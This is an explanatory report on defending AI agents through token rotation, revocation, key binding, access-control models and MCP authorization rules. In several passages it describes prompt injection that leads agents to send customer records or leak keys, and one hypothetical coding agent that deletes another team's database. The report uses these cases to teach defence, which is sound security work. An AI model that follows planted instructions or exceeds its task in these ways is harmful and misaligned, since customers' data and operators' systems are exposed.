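# Token rotation, access control and behaviour monitoring as defences for AI agents

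## AI agents, their credentials and how they are misused

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through tools. For example, it might search a mailbox, look up a customer, edit code or start a server. Most of these actions happen on other systems, which require a credential. A credential is any secret or signed object that proves a right of access, such as a password, a key or a certificate. A thief who copies an agent's credentials can often do whatever the agent can do. An agent can also misuse its own valid credentials without any attacker being involved.

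Operators have three main defences. They give credentials short lifetimes, or replace them often, so that a stolen one soon stops working. They use access rules to limit which operations and data each credential covers, so that a thief or a misbehaving agent can reach only part of the company's systems. They also monitor what agents do, so that someone notices unusual behaviour and can step in.

All three defences are older than language models, but the number of tools available to agents has grown quickly. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) cites a count of 177,436 agent tools created between November 2024 and February 2026. The count covers only public code for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to tools. A growing share of those tools take actions.

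### How an agent acts

A language model only produces text, so developers surround it with ordinary software, called the host program, that turns the text into action. The host program gives the model a list of tools with a description of each. To use a tool, the model writes a structured request containing the tool's name, such as "look up customer", and details such as a customer number. The host program attaches a credential and sends the request to the service that keeps the customer records. The service checks the credential and accepts or refuses the request. The host program then adds the response to the model's input, and the model chooses its next step.

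The model's decision to call a tool is only a proposal. Surapani and colleagues stress that the rest of the system must still establish who is making the request (authentication), decide whether that party may take this particular action (authorization), enforce the decision and keep a record. Authentication can identify exactly which agent is calling without showing whether anyone asked the agent to make this call.

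### Tokens, keys and principals

Account owners used to give a program access by sharing their password. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012) lists several problems with this. The program had to store the password, typically in readable form, and it could access the whole account. The owner also could not revoke one program's access without changing the password for all of them.

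OAuth, the standard that Hardt edited, replaces the password with an access token, a string that represents a specific permission for a set time, usually minutes or hours. In Hardt's example, a printing service fetches a woman's photos from a photo-sharing site without learning her password. She gives her approval to a token issuer, which OAuth calls the authorization server. The issuer gives the printing service a token, and the photo site checks it when the service requests the photos.

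To avoid requesting that approval again every hour, the issuer can also give the program a refresh token, a longer-lived credential that the program exchanges for new access tokens. The program sends the refresh token only to the issuer, never to the service that holds the data.

*The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework: Bearer Token Usage* (Jones and Hardt, 2012) defines a bearer token as one that works for anyone who holds it, with no further proof. A token's scope is the set of operations and resources it permits, for example reading mail but not sending it. Under this standard, a service that refuses a request returns one error if the token has expired or been revoked, and a different one if the token is valid but its scope is too narrow. After the first error, the program may fetch a new token and try again.

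In many systems, a service tells real tokens from forged ones by checking a signature. The issuer signs each token with a signing key, a secret that only the issuer should have, and the service verifies the signature without contacting the issuer. This is fast and works across organisations, but anyone who obtains the signing key can make tokens that pass the check.

A credential expires when it stops being valid on a fixed date or after a fixed time. Rotation means replacing a credential with a new one and invalidating the old one. Revocation means invalidating a credential before it expires, typically because someone suspects it has been stolen.

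A principal is any person, agent or service whose authority a request can carry. Surapani and colleagues arrange principals in five layers: the human who wants something done, the organisation that runs the agent, the main agent, its sub-agents, and the services that do the work. A request can carry the authority of several principals at once, and a service may be able to identify only the nearest one.

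### A support agent and its credentials

A company that sells accounting software might use a support agent that reads customer records and the support mailbox, and answers customers. When a complaint reveals a bug, the support agent hands the fix to a coding sub-agent, which has access to the company's code repository and to a cloud account where the company tests and runs its software.

Suppose a customer writes that exporting invoices crashes the program. The support agent reads the message, looks up which version the customer has, and sends a description of the bug to the coding agent. The coding agent changes the code, tests it on a cloud server and reports back to the support agent, which replies to the customer. The whole process uses two agents and four services and involves no employees.

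| Credential | What it permits | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Support agent's login secret | Proves to the token issuer that the support agent is asking | Support agent's host program |
| Two refresh tokens | Fetching new access tokens for the customer records and the mailbox | Support agent's host program |
| Access token for customer records | Reading all records, for one hour | Support agent's host program |
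| Access token for the mailbox | Reading and sending mail, for one hour | Support agent's host program |
| Hand-over token | Giving tasks to the coding agent, for one hour | Support agent's host program |
| Coding agent's login secret | Proves to the token issuer that the coding agent is asking | Coding agent's host program |
| Access token for the cloud account | Starting, changing and deleting servers and storage, for one hour | Coding agent's host program |
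| Repository key | Reading and changing code, with no expiry date | Coding agent's host program and a nightly build script |
| Signing key | Making any of the access tokens above | The company's token issuer |

The access tokens are all bearer tokens. *Protecting Tokens and Assertions from Forgery, Theft, and Misuse* (Galluzzo and Regenscheid, 2025), draft guidance for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), generally recommends a maximum lifetime of one hour. The refresh tokens exist because the head of support approved access to the records and the mailbox once, when the company installed the agent.

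A developer created the repository key by hand before the company had any agents, and the build script still uses it. Keys like this are also bearer secrets, and Surapani and colleagues cite studies showing that organisations frequently mishandle them.

The right-hand column lists no models because the host programs hold the secrets and attach them to requests. But the coding agent can run commands on its own machine, where the repository key is stored in a file, so the model could read the key by opening that file.

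Each step in the invoice case also needs its own permission. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) gives the example of an assistant that prepares a report from approved records. The assistant may be allowed to read a document without being allowed to send it anywhere. Similarly, the support agent's permission to read a customer's record does not by itself allow it to paste the record into a bug description for the coding agent.

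### Five kinds of misuse

The simplest misuse is token theft, in which an outsider copies a token and uses it from another computer. For example, a developer might post a log file on a public forum without removing the support agent's access token for the customer records. A stranger could then use the token to download records, and the service would receive a valid token from the wrong computer. Logs are a realistic route for this kind of theft. Jones and Hardt advise against putting tokens in web addresses partly because servers are so likely to log them.

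A foothold gives an outside attacker lasting access to a machine or account, from which they can fetch fresh credentials instead of relying on a stolen copy. For example, an attacker plants malware on the server that runs the support agent's host program, and the malware copies the new access tokens that arrive every hour. Guidance on tokens does not always cover this case. Galluzzo and Regenscheid list forged, redirected and replayed tokens and compromised signing keys as threats, but note that the list does not provide comprehensive protection against malware or compromised machines.

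An attacker with no credentials can still trick a program into using its legitimate authority for them. Such a program is called a confused deputy. Attackers usually do this to AI agents through prompt injection, which means putting text in data the agent reads to make it follow their instructions. For example, a message in the support mailbox could look like a complaint but include an instruction to email fifty customers' records to an outside address. If the support agent follows the instruction, it uses its own valid tokens, so the service receives a real token from the right computer.

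Kim, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI*, distinguish direct injection, where the attacker controls part of what the user submits, from indirect injection, where the attacker plants text in a web page or document that the agent later retrieves. They also describe attacks that contain no instructions, only false data, such as wrong values for a payment. Surapani and colleagues argue that prompt injection is a way around authorization, because it gives a stranger's words the authority of the person the agent serves, and that treating it purely as a weakness of the model misses this. The difficulty is clear with a mailbox, which the agent needs permission to read but which is also full of text that nobody at the company wrote or checked.

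Sometimes an agent exceeds its task without any attacker being involved. Suppose someone asks the coding agent to fix the invoice export. It finds the test server's disk full and deletes a stored database that another team needs. Part of the problem is how people instruct agents. An instruction such as "triage these tickets" states a goal, but Surapani and colleagues observe that it contains nothing a machine could check about permitted operations, recipients or time limits. The coding agent does get the export working again, but Zhou and Zhang note that finishing a task does not show that the agent stayed within the authority its user gave it.

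Finally, an attacker can compromise a signing key or the token issuer itself. For example, an attacker who copies the company's signing key can make a token for the cloud account in the coding agent's name, without the agent requesting one. Because one issuer can serve many services, a stolen key may give access to all of them. Galluzzo and Regenscheid cite attackers who used a stolen signing key to read the email of senior US officials. In Fierce Network's *Identity token management is critical for CSPs in the AI era*, Galluzzo says such attacks are much harder to detect and deal with because the forged tokens look legitimate.

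An attack can change from one kind to another. A planted email might lead the coding agent to print the repository key in a public bug report. The attacker then holds a stolen credential and no longer needs the agent.

### How agents differ from ordinary service accounts

Companies have given credentials to programs for decades. A service account is an identity for a program, such as a backup job or a payroll script, and its tokens can be stolen just as an agent's can. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, which maintains login standards, describes an agent that calls an outside service as essentially a client application like any other. According to the paper, existing OAuth methods work well when the agent and its services belong to one organisation and the user waits for the work to finish, but they may fall short when the work crosses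 organisations, runs unattended or serves several people at once.

The largest difference is that agents choose their path at run time. A backup job makes the same calls every night, so an engineer can read its code and list the permissions it needs. Zhou and Zhang describe such programs as having a call graph (the map of which part of a system calls which) fixed in code, whereas an agent works out its sequence of calls as it runs. Whoever sets up the support agent has to guess what it will need, and it is easiest to grant broad permissions. The guess also goes out of date. Surapani and colleagues warn that an agent's reach grows whenever someone connects another tool, even if nobody changes the agent's code.

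Agents also read untrusted text and act on it. A model receives its instructions and the material it is working on as one body of text, so a sentence in the material can act as an instruction. A payroll script, by contrast, treats spreadsheet cells as data, so a cell containing "pay this person double" has no effect on it. Kim and colleagues see a general trade-off, in that the more freely an agent takes in outside material and decides its own steps, the more openings an attacker has.

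Older automation, such as a backup job, is also fast, but AI agents do fast work that nobody specified in advance. South expects that if users have to approve each step as a safeguard, they will face thousands of requests as agents multiply and start approving them by reflex.

When agents share credentials with people or other software, it is hard to tell who acted. According to South, services often cannot distinguish an agent's actions from those of the user whose access it borrows. South also finds no popular protocol for an agent that serves a team whose members have different rights. Surapani and colleagues describe "shadow agents", unregistered automations that may run on shared keys that do not identify who acted. The accounting company already has this problem, because its repository log shows the same key whether the coding agent or the build script made a change. CISA (2026), the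 US cybersecurity agency, named gaps in accountability among the risks in guidance on agents that it released in May with five partner agencies.

Finally, an agent may keep working long after the person it acts for has left. South points out that long tasks can outlast the access tokens they started with. The host program then has to obtain new tokens with nobody there to approve them, so it needs access to a longer-lived credential.

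## How short-lived tokens are issued, rotated and revoked

The operator of a long-running agent therefore needs a way to replace its tokens automatically and to stop replacing them when something goes wrong.

The OAuth standard covers most of how short-lived tokens are issued, rotated and revoked. OAuth 2.0, published in 2012, is still in force. *The OAuth 2.1 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, Parecki and Lodderstedt, 2026) is intended to replace it, and merges later security advice into the main text and removes features that proved insecure. It is still a draft, dated 3 September 2026, and the working group plans to submit it for approval in December. South reports that MCP's developers have already settled on OAuth 2.1. The IETF, the standards body responsible for OAuth, also published approved security guidance in January 2025 as a Best Current Practice.

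### From consent to expiry

When the accounting company installed the support agent, the host program sent the head of support's browser to the token issuer with a list of the permissions it was requesting. She logged in and approved the list. The issuer then sent her browser back to the host program with an authorization code, which is a temporary credential. The program exchanged the code for tokens directly with the issuer, so the tokens never passed through the browser.

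An attacker might intercept the authorization code on its way back to the host program. OAuth 2.1 therefore requires a step called PKCE, which stops anyone else from using the code. The host program generates a random secret at the start and sends the issuer a hash of it (a fingerprint from which nobody can work out the secret). It reveals the secret only when it exchanges the code for a token, so an attacker who has only the code can't complete the exchange.

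During the exchange, the issuer checks the code and the program's login secret. It then returns an access token, usually with its lifetime in seconds, and may also return a refresh token. The issuer may grant fewer permissions than the program requested, but it must then list the ones it granted.

No one has to consent when the coding agent gets a token, because an administrator set its permissions in advance. Its host program presents its login secret and receives an access token. This is OAuth's client credentials grant. The program doesn't need a refresh token because it can repeat the request at any time, but anyone who steals the login secret can make the same request.

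Each time a host program uses an access token, the service checks its expiry and scope. Hardt and colleagues explain that the issuer evaluates the access policy only when it creates a token, so services don't have to evaluate it on every request. As a result, if an administrator withdraws the support agent's access to customer records at 10:10, a token issued at 10:00 may still work until 11:00.

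When the access token expires, the host program sends the issuer its refresh token and login secret. The issuer checks that the refresh token belongs to this program and that the original approval still stands. The new access token may cover less than the head of support approved, but not more.

Refresh tokens also stop working, and less predictably. An issuer might let one expire if the program goes seven days without using it, or revoke it when the user changes her password. OAuth has no field for telling the program when a refresh token will expire, because the program could not act on the information. Once the refresh token stops working, the program must ask for approval again. If the head of support changes her password on a Friday evening, the agent could therefore be stopped until she approves it again on Monday.

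### Refresh tokens that work only once

A stolen refresh token is more useful to a thief than a stolen access token, because the thief can use it to get new access tokens for everything the user approved. To use the support agent's refresh token, a thief would also need the agent's login secret. But many agents, such as a coding assistant installed on a developer's laptop, cannot keep a login secret. OAuth calls these public clients, and both the OAuth 2.1 draft and the IETF guidance require the issuer either to tie their refresh tokens to a private key or to rotate them.

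With rotation, each refresh token works once. Suppose a thief copies a refresh token, R1, from the developer's laptop and uses it before the assistant does. The issuer gives the thief an access token and a new refresh token, R2, and retires R1. When the assistant later presents R1, the issuer can detect that two parties hold copies, but it can't identify the thief. It revokes R2, so neither party can get new access tokens. The developer then has to approve the assistant again.

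Developers call the chain of refresh tokens issued from one approval a "token family", and they call the check for reused retired tokens "reuse detection". The 2025 guidance tells issuers to revoke the active refresh token when a retired one is reused. The OAuth 2.1 draft adds that issuers will also revoke the approval behind that token.

Reuse detection shortens a thief's access but does not prevent the theft. The thief has access until the assistant next refreshes, and any access token already issued may last longer. If the developer has stopped using the assistant, the stolen refresh token is never used a second time, and the thief can keep refreshing. Malware that copies only access tokens never triggers the check.

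The check can also raise a false alarm. Suppose the accounting company runs ten copies of the support agent, all reading the same stored refresh token, and the token's issuer rotates refresh tokens for every client. The mailbox token expires, and two copies send R1 to the issuer within the same second. The first receives R2. The issuer can't distinguish the second copy's request from a thief's, so it revokes the family. All ten copies lose access to the mailbox until the head of support approves it again.

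Aident's *Claude Code MCP Unauthorized?* relays a user's report of this failure in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Several processes started within seconds of each other. One refreshed its token, another received an error, and every session then needed new authorization. This is a second-hand account of one report, so it shows that the failure occurs but not how often.

tianpan.co's *Your OAuth Tokens Expire Mid-Task* (2026) points out that agents are especially prone to this, because one agent might make ten tool calls at once to the same service. The post also describes rotation as the default in OAuth 2.1, which overstates the draft. Public clients may use key-bound refresh tokens instead, and for programs with a login secret rotation is optional.

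The usual remedy is a lock, which lets one process refresh the tokens while the others wait and then read the result. A log in the forum thread *Cursor does not refresh OAuth access tokens for MCP Servers* shows the Cursor code editor taking such a lock, refreshing, saving the new tokens and releasing the lock in 165 milliseconds. The lock has to cover everything that shares the refresh token. In *Running into 'invalid_grant' issues with MRRT*, a support thread at the login company Auth0, one refresh token served several services but the software kept a separate lock for each, so two refreshes could run in parallel and trigger reuse detection.

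The process that loses the race can do damage even without a strict issuer. A fix published on GitHub corrected a command-line tool in which the losing process received an error, treated the session as over and deleted the stored credentials, including those the winner had just saved. The repaired tool waits briefly and looks for a newer session before deleting anything. WorkOS's *OAuth token refresh has a race condition* (2026) recommends a conditional write, in which a process saves its result only if the stored token has not changed since the process read it. This stops a slow process from overwriting newer tokens with older ones, but it does not stop two processes from both sending R1 to the issuer.

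Some issuers tolerate a little reuse, because the network sometimes loses a response and a legitimate program has to retry. Connect2id (2023) added an optional grace period to its token server, five seconds by default, during which a program can repeat a request with the old refresh token. Shopify, which runs online shops, allows an hour, according to the developer thread *Is the 1-hour refresh-token retry window a stable contract*. The developer who started the thread worries that Shopify will move to strict rotation, since a single interrupted refresh would then cut off a shop until its owner reopened the app. But a grace period also lets a thief use a retired token without triggering reuse detection, and an hour gives the thief much longer to do so than five seconds.

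Giving each copy of the agent its own refresh token avoids the problem, as does having a single component handle refreshes for all the copies.

### Getting a first credential without a stored secret

If an administrator stores the coding agent's login secret in a file, anyone who copies the file can request new tokens until someone changes the secret. Moving the secret to a password vault only partly solves the problem, because the agent then needs a credential to open the vault.

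Workload identity avoids the stored secret by giving a program an identity on evidence of where it runs and what it is. The best-known specification is SPIFFE, and SPIRE is software that implements it. SPIFFE is an open specification from an industry foundation, not an IETF standard, though an IETF working group called WIMSE is developing related ones. SPIRE works as follows:

1. An administrator registers a rule in advance. For example, the identity "coding agent" might belong to any process that runs from a particular container image (a packaged copy of a program) under a particular user account on the company's machines.
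2. A SPIRE helper on each machine proves which machine it is on. On a rented cloud server, it can send a description of the server signed by the cloud provider. SPIRE's central server checks the signature and whether the machine belongs to the company.
3. The coding agent's host program asks the helper for its identity over a connection that exists only inside the machine. It presents no secret. The helper asks the operating system which process is calling, then looks up that process's user account and container image.
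4. If these match the rule, the program receives a short-lived certificate or signed token. The helper replaces it before it expires.

The host program can then present this identity to the token issuer instead of a login secret, provided the issuer accepts it.

Cloud providers run similar services. A program on a cloud server can usually request a token from a special local address. The only evidence of the program's identity is that the request came from that server, so other programs on the same server can often get the token too.

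A program that runs outside the cloud needs another way to get a temporary credential. The nightly build script, for instance, might run on an outside build platform. The platform gives each job a signed statement of which repository and branch it came from, and the job sends this to the cloud's token service. The service checks the signature against the platform's published keys, and checks that the statement is addressed to it and has not expired. It then compares the repository and branch with a rule the company wrote. If every check passes, it returns the credential. The rule has to be specific, because one that accepted any statement from the platform would also accept jobs belonging to its other customers.

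*AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) rates this kind of workload identity as the most mature option for authenticating agents, but stresses that it authenticates the container and not its contents. It can establish that a trusted process is calling, but not what that process will do next. For example, a command that the coding agent's model runs in the agent's container and under its account may match the same rule as the agent. If a planted instruction leads the model to ask the helper for a certificate, the helper may well provide one. Workload identity removes the file that a thief could copy, but it does not prevent prompt injection.

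### Replacing a static key without an outage

Suppose a coding agent and a nightly build script share a company's repository key. If an administrator replaces the key without updating both programs, any program still using the old key will stop working.

The safe method keeps two keys valid for a while. The administrator creates a second key and leaves the first one active. She gives the new key to the coding agent and then to the build script, and confirms that each works. She then checks the repository's log for further use of the old key, to find forgotten copies, such as one in a script that a former employee wrote to run at the end of each quarter. When the old key has gone unused for long enough, she disables it, so that she can re-enable it if something breaks, and deletes it later.

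How long to wait before revoking an old key depends on the program that uses it least often. Watching the log for a day would catch a nightly build but miss a script that runs once a quarter. Giving each program its own key would also help, because the log would then show which programs were still using an old one.

After a theft, the administrator instead disables the old key first, accepting that the build may fail, because the thief can use the key until it is disabled. She also needs to look for anything the thief created, such as extra keys or accounts, since replacing the stolen key does not remove them. If she puts the new key in the same readable file, anyone with access to that machine can copy it again.

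Rotating the issuer's signing key requires the same overlap, but the order of the steps matters more. Services check tokens with the matching public key, which they often cache. The issuer therefore publishes the new public key first, waits for services to pick it up, and only then starts signing with the new private key. It keeps the old public key available until the last token signed with the old private key has expired. If someone has stolen the signing key, the issuer withdraws the matching public key immediately. Once services drop their cached copies, they reject all tokens signed with the stolen key, including genuine ones.

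### Long tasks, wrong clocks and a missing issuer

Short-lived tokens need refreshing more often, and a failed refresh can interrupt a job. Suppose the coding agent starts a three-hour test on a cloud server and its access token lasts one hour. When the test ends, the agent needs a new token to delete the server. If the refresh fails, the server keeps running and the company keeps paying for it.

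Scalekit, which sells login software for agents, warns that an expired token can show up as an empty result, which the model then interprets as meaning there is no data. The support agent, for example, might search customer records, get nothing back, and tell a paying customer that she has no account. An ordinary program can make the same mistake, but a language model is good at following it with a plausible next step. The host program should therefore catch the service's error and handle it in code instead of passing an empty result to the model.

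A host program can refresh a token shortly before it expires or wait until a service refuses it. tianpan.co argues for doing both. Waiting for a refusal delays every call queued behind the failed one, while refreshing early does not help if someone has revoked the token or a clock is wrong. Neither method works if the refresh token is no longer valid. The program then has to save its progress and ask a person for approval, which may take hours.

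A service checks a token's expiry time against its own clock. If that clock runs two minutes fast, the service refuses tokens two minutes early, and if it runs slow, it accepts them late. Services usually allow a small margin for such differences. A two-minute margin hardly matters for a one-hour token, but it lengthens the life of a five-minute token by 40 percent. The issuer can reduce this problem for the host program by sending the lifetime as a number of seconds, which the program can count from the moment the token arrives.

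If the issuer goes down, agents can't refresh their tokens. Those calling services that check tokens offline can keep working until their current tokens expire. An agent that refreshes an hourly token at the halfway point will have at least 30 minutes left when an outage starts, while one that refreshes just before expiry may have almost none. When the issuer returns, all the waiting agents will try to refresh at once, so well-designed agents space out their attempts by random intervals.

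An operator could avoid most of these problems by issuing tokens that outlast the longest task, but a stolen token would then also work for longer.

### How quickly a revoked token stops working

Services may still accept a token after its issuer has revoked it. Hardt and colleagues divide access tokens into self-encoded and reference tokens. A self-encoded token contains its own permissions and expiry time, and is usually signed by the issuer. A service can check it offline, but the check shows only that the token was valid when the issuer signed it. A reference token is a long random string that the service has to look up, typically by querying the issuer through a standard method called token introspection. The response can reflect a revocation made a second earlier.

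Suppose a stranger steals the support agent's token for the customer records. The issuer created the token at 10:00 and it expires at 11:00. The company notices the theft at 10:15 and revokes the token.

| How the service checks tokens | When the stolen token stops working | What happens if the issuer is down |
|---|---|---|
| Offline, by signature | 11:00 | Current tokens work until they expire |
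| Lookup on every request | The next request after 10:15 | The service cannot check any token |
| Lookup, reusing each answer for five minutes | 10:20 at the latest | Tokens work until the last answer runs out |
| Offline, plus revocation messages | When the service receives the message and acts on it | Current tokens work, but messages may not arrive |

Lookups give the company control, but they add a network request to each call and depend on the issuer. Offline checks are fast and keep working through an outage, but they give the thief in this example another 45 minutes, long enough for a script to read a great many records. It therefore makes sense to use lookups for dangerous operations, such as deleting servers, and offline checks for routine ones.

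The same delay applies to reuse detection. When an issuer cancels a token family, all further refreshes stop immediately, but an access token that services check offline remains valid until it expires.

### Telling other services to end a session

The last row of the table describes continuous access evaluation, in which the service still checks tokens offline but also receives updates that should change whether it accepts them. Without these updates, a mail service may keep accepting an account's tokens even after the issuer has detected that an attacker controls the account.

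The OpenID Foundation's Shared Signals Framework gives services a common way to exchange security events. The Foundation approved it as a final specification in September 2025, together with two sets of message types. The Continuous Access Evaluation Profile (CAEP) covers changes during a session, such as the session being revoked, a credential being replaced or a device falling out of compliance. RISC covers the security of whole accounts, such as a disabled account or a compromised password.

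The issuer and the mail service first agree on a stream, which defines the events the issuer will report and whom they concern. When an administrator ends the support agent's session, the issuer signs a short message naming the session and the event. It either sends the message to the mail service or holds it until the mail service next collects its messages. The mail service checks the signature, finds the session and refuses that session's tokens from then on. The message format and both delivery methods are IETF standards.

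Microsoft runs its own version across its cloud services. When a service is notified of a relevant change, it rejects the token and responds with an instruction to get a new one, and the issuer applies the current policy before granting it. The program must be built to handle this instruction, or it will treat the rejection as an ordinary failure. Because access can now end before a token expires, Microsoft can issue longer-lived tokens for these sessions, which also makes the sessions less vulnerable to an outage at the issuer.

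Signals help only between services that have set up a stream, and the receiver decides what to do with each message. If the issuer reports that the head of support's account is compromised, the mail service may end her sessions but not those of the agent she approved months ago. Ending both requires a record, made in advance, that links the agent to her. A person or system also has to notice the problem before a signal can be sent.

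### Tokens tied to a private key

The measures described so far limit how long a stolen token works. A thief cannot use a sender-constrained token at all without a private key that stays with the program the token was issued to. The OAuth 2.1 draft recommends such tokens but does not require them. Two methods are in use, and both are IETF standards.

Mutual TLS, standardised for OAuth in 2020, relies on the encrypted connection between program and service. Normally only the service proves its identity when the connection opens, but with mutual TLS the program also presents a certificate and proves that it holds the matching private key. The issuer puts a fingerprint of the certificate in the access token, and the service checks that it matches the certificate used on the connection.

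Fett, Campbell and colleagues (2023), in *OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP)*, define a method that works inside ordinary web requests, which is easier for programs that do not control their own connections. The host program creates a key pair, and the issuer ties the access token to the public key. With every request, the program then sends the token and a fresh proof, a small message signed with the private key. The signature covers these fields:

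| Field in the proof | What it prevents |
|---|---|
| Public key | Use of the token with some other key |
| Request method and web address | Reuse of the proof for a different operation or service |
| Time of creation | Use of an old proof |
| Unique identifier | A second use of the same proof, if the service remembers recent ones |
| Hash of the access token | Use of the proof with a different token |
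| Random value from the server, if it demands one | Use of proofs that an attacker prepared in advance |

A stranger who copies one of these tokens from a posted log file cannot produce a valid proof, so the records service refuses the request. If the log also contains a recent proof, the stranger can briefly try to repeat that kind of request, unless the service tracks proof identifiers. Services have good reason to track them because a proof does not cover the body of the request. A captured proof for sending one email could therefore be used to send a different one.

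The protection also depends on each service making the check, because a service that doesn't support DPoP will probably accept the token as an ordinary bearer token. DPoP doesn't protect credentials outside OAuth, such as the company's repository key.

An attacker with a foothold on the support agent's server can defeat both methods. The IETF guidance warns that sender-constrained tokens lose their security when an attacker obtains both the token and the key, for example through corrupted client software. Malware on the server can copy both from the host program's memory and use them anywhere. If the company keeps the private key in a hardware module that never releases it, the malware can still use the module to sign proofs. According to the guidance, the hardware at least prevents use of the token while the module is out of the attacker's reach. The attacker then has to work through the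 company's server and loses access when the company cleans or disconnects it.

Prompt injection does not even require a foothold, because the host program signs a perfectly valid proof for whatever request the misled agent makes.

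## How access control limits an agent across several systems

A misled agent sends genuine requests with valid credentials, so short token lifetimes and private keys do not stop it. The damage depends on what those credentials permit.

A valid token with the right scope is not enough to justify a request. Surapani and colleagues argue that the system must also check whose authority the agent is using, for which task, through which chain of delegation and on which object.

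### Roles, attributes and tasks

With role-based access control, an administrator attaches permissions to a role and assigns the role to a person or program. The accounting company could create a "support agent" role with permission to read all customer records and send mail. Roles are easy to set up and audit, but the agent has the same permissions whatever it is working on.

Attribute-based access control decides whether to allow each request based on facts about the requester, the object, the action and the circumstances. For example, a rule might let the support agent read a customer's record only while that customer has an open complaint. The rule is only as reliable as the facts it checks. If anyone can open a complaint in another customer's name by sending an email, an attacker can do so to give the agent access to that customer's record.

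A per-task permission covers one job and ends with it. Zhou and Zhang describe it as granting part of the user's authority under stated conditions. While handling the invoice complaint, the support agent could only read that customer's record and reply to that customer.

Suppose the planted complaint that asks for fifty customers' records comes from an attacker who is himself a customer. If the agent follows it, the result depends on the permission model:

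| Permission model | What the agent can do while handling his complaint | What the attacker can get |
|---|---|---|
| Role-based | Read all records and send mail to anyone | All fifty records |
| Attribute-based | Read records of customers with open complaints and send mail to anyone | The records of those among the fifty who have open complaints |
| Per-task | Read the attacker's record and reply to him | His own record |

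Per-task permissions are the hardest to write, because the agent only discovers what access it needs as it works. Zhou and Zhang suggest authorizing limited exploration first and treating any further access as a separate request. Software can also choose the permissions. MiniScope, a research system, selects those that cover the agent's proposed plan.

But a plan may need more access than the task requires. The coding agent could reproduce the invoice bug with the customer's real invoices or with invented ones. If it plans to use the real ones, software that trims permissions to fit the plan would still grant access to them. Zhou and Zhang therefore want the agent to look for an adequate plan within its existing permissions before it asks for more. Such a plan π satisfies A(π) ⊆ G, where A(π) is the set of permissions π needs and G is the current grant.

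A permission can also lose its restrictions when it is turned into a token. In one of Zhou and Zhang's examples, a user allows an agent to send one summary to Alice, but the issuer creates a token that permits sending any mail. The mail service checks the token correctly and would deliver anything to anyone. To keep the restriction, the company has to either put it in the token in a form that the mail service enforces or enforce it before the request reaches the service.

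### A separate token for each hop

Suppose a support engineer asks the support agent to get customer 4411's invoice export fixed. The support agent looks up the customer and hands the bug to the coding agent, which starts a test server in the cloud account. With OAuth token exchange, an IETF standard since 2020, each of these calls can use a different token.

When the engineer logs in, the support agent's host program receives a token in her name. To call the records service, the program sends the issuer this token, its own credential, the name of the service and the permissions it is requesting. The issuer checks the token and the credential, applies its policy and returns a new token. The coding agent's host program later does the same with the token that came with its task.

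| Field in the token | Support agent calls customer records | Support agent calls coding agent | Coding agent calls cloud account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject (whose authority) | Support engineer | Support engineer | Support engineer |
| Acting party | Support agent | Support agent | Coding agent, with the support agent listed as an earlier actor |
| Audience (who may accept it) | Records service | Coding agent | Cloud account |
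| Scope | Read customer 4411 | Submit one bug fix | Start and delete test servers |
| Expiry | 10 minutes | 30 minutes | 10 minutes |

A token that names both the engineer and the acting agent lets the service record both, which closes the gap in the logs that South describes. But the standard lets an issuer leave out the agent, and the cloud account's log would then read as if the engineer had started the server herself. Under the standard, services are meant to base their decision on the current actor only, even when a token lists earlier ones, so the cloud account can't use that list to refuse work that began with the support agent.

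Exchanging one token for another does not automatically reduce an agent's permissions. For example, a coding agent might receive a token for submitting a bug fix and exchange it for one that can start servers. The token issuer needs rules to check that the bug fix justifies a test server and that the engineer the agent works for may use one. If those rules are loose, the agent can gain more access with each exchange.

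The support agent could skip the exchange and give the coding agent its own hourly token for the customer records. The coding agent could then read every customer's record, and the log would attribute those reads to the support agent. If the company revoked the token to stop the coding agent, it would also cut off the support agent. A token that several services accept is even more dangerous, because any service that receives it can use it at the others. For instance, a badly run test service might be able to read the support mailbox.

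### What the Model Context Protocol requires

Many of these calls now go through MCP. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports more than 400 million monthly downloads of the protocol's software kits. The current specification dates from 28 July 2026, and the Model Context Protocol (2026) roadmap schedules the next one for 30 March 2027.

A Model Context Protocol (MCP) server is a program that offers tools to agents, such as a customer record lookup. The MCP client is the part of the host program that connects to the server. The protocol's *Authorization* (2026) makes authorization optional. Servers that support it and communicate over the web should follow the specification's rules. Servers that communicate directly with a host program on the same machine should instead take credentials from their environment, the settings they receive when they start. Other programs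 running under the same user account can often read those settings.

The main rules for web connections concern the audience of a token:

- The client must tell the issuer which MCP server it wants a token for, even if the issuer ignores this information.
- The server must check that the issuer made the token for it, and refuse any other token.
- The server must not pass the client's token on. If it needs to call another service, it uses a separate token from that service's issuer.

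These rules stop a token for one service from working at another if everyone follows them. According to the Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026), binding a token to its audience depends on support from the issuer. A server that receives a token with no audience must refuse it unless it can verify in another way that the token was meant for it.

Another rule covers MCP servers that act as a front for an outside service. Such a server may have a single registration with the service, which keeps a record that a user has already approved the server. An attacker could register a new client with the MCP server and try to use that earlier approval. The server must therefore ask the user to approve each newly registered client before forwarding the client's request to the outside service.

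An agent that connects to many servers may also deal with many issuers, and an attacker could control one of them. The attacker might trick the client into handing over an authorization code from an honest issuer. To prevent this, the client must record which issuer it chose and compare it with the issuer named in the response. Issuers do not yet have to include their name, though the Model Context Protocol maintainers expect to require it in a future version.

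If a token lacks a permission, the server should reply with a list of the permissions that the operation needs. A client acting for a user should then request a new token. It asks for its earlier permissions too, so that it doesn't lose them, and a token can therefore accumulate permissions over a long task. A planted instruction could also trigger such a request, and the company then depends on the issuer's policy, or on a user who reads the approval screen carefully, to block it.

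The July version also removed sessions from the protocol. According to the Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026), a server that needs to keep information between calls now gives the client a reference, which the client sends back as an ordinary tool argument. Since the model writes those arguments, the server should check that the token's holder is entitled to use the reference.

*MCP's Auth Hardening*, a review of the release candidate by the security vendor Tigera, lists agent identity, delegation, audit and authorization of individual requests as still outside the specification. An MCP server can follow every rule in the specification and still have no way to check whether a call serves the engineer's task.

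### Carrying identity between companies

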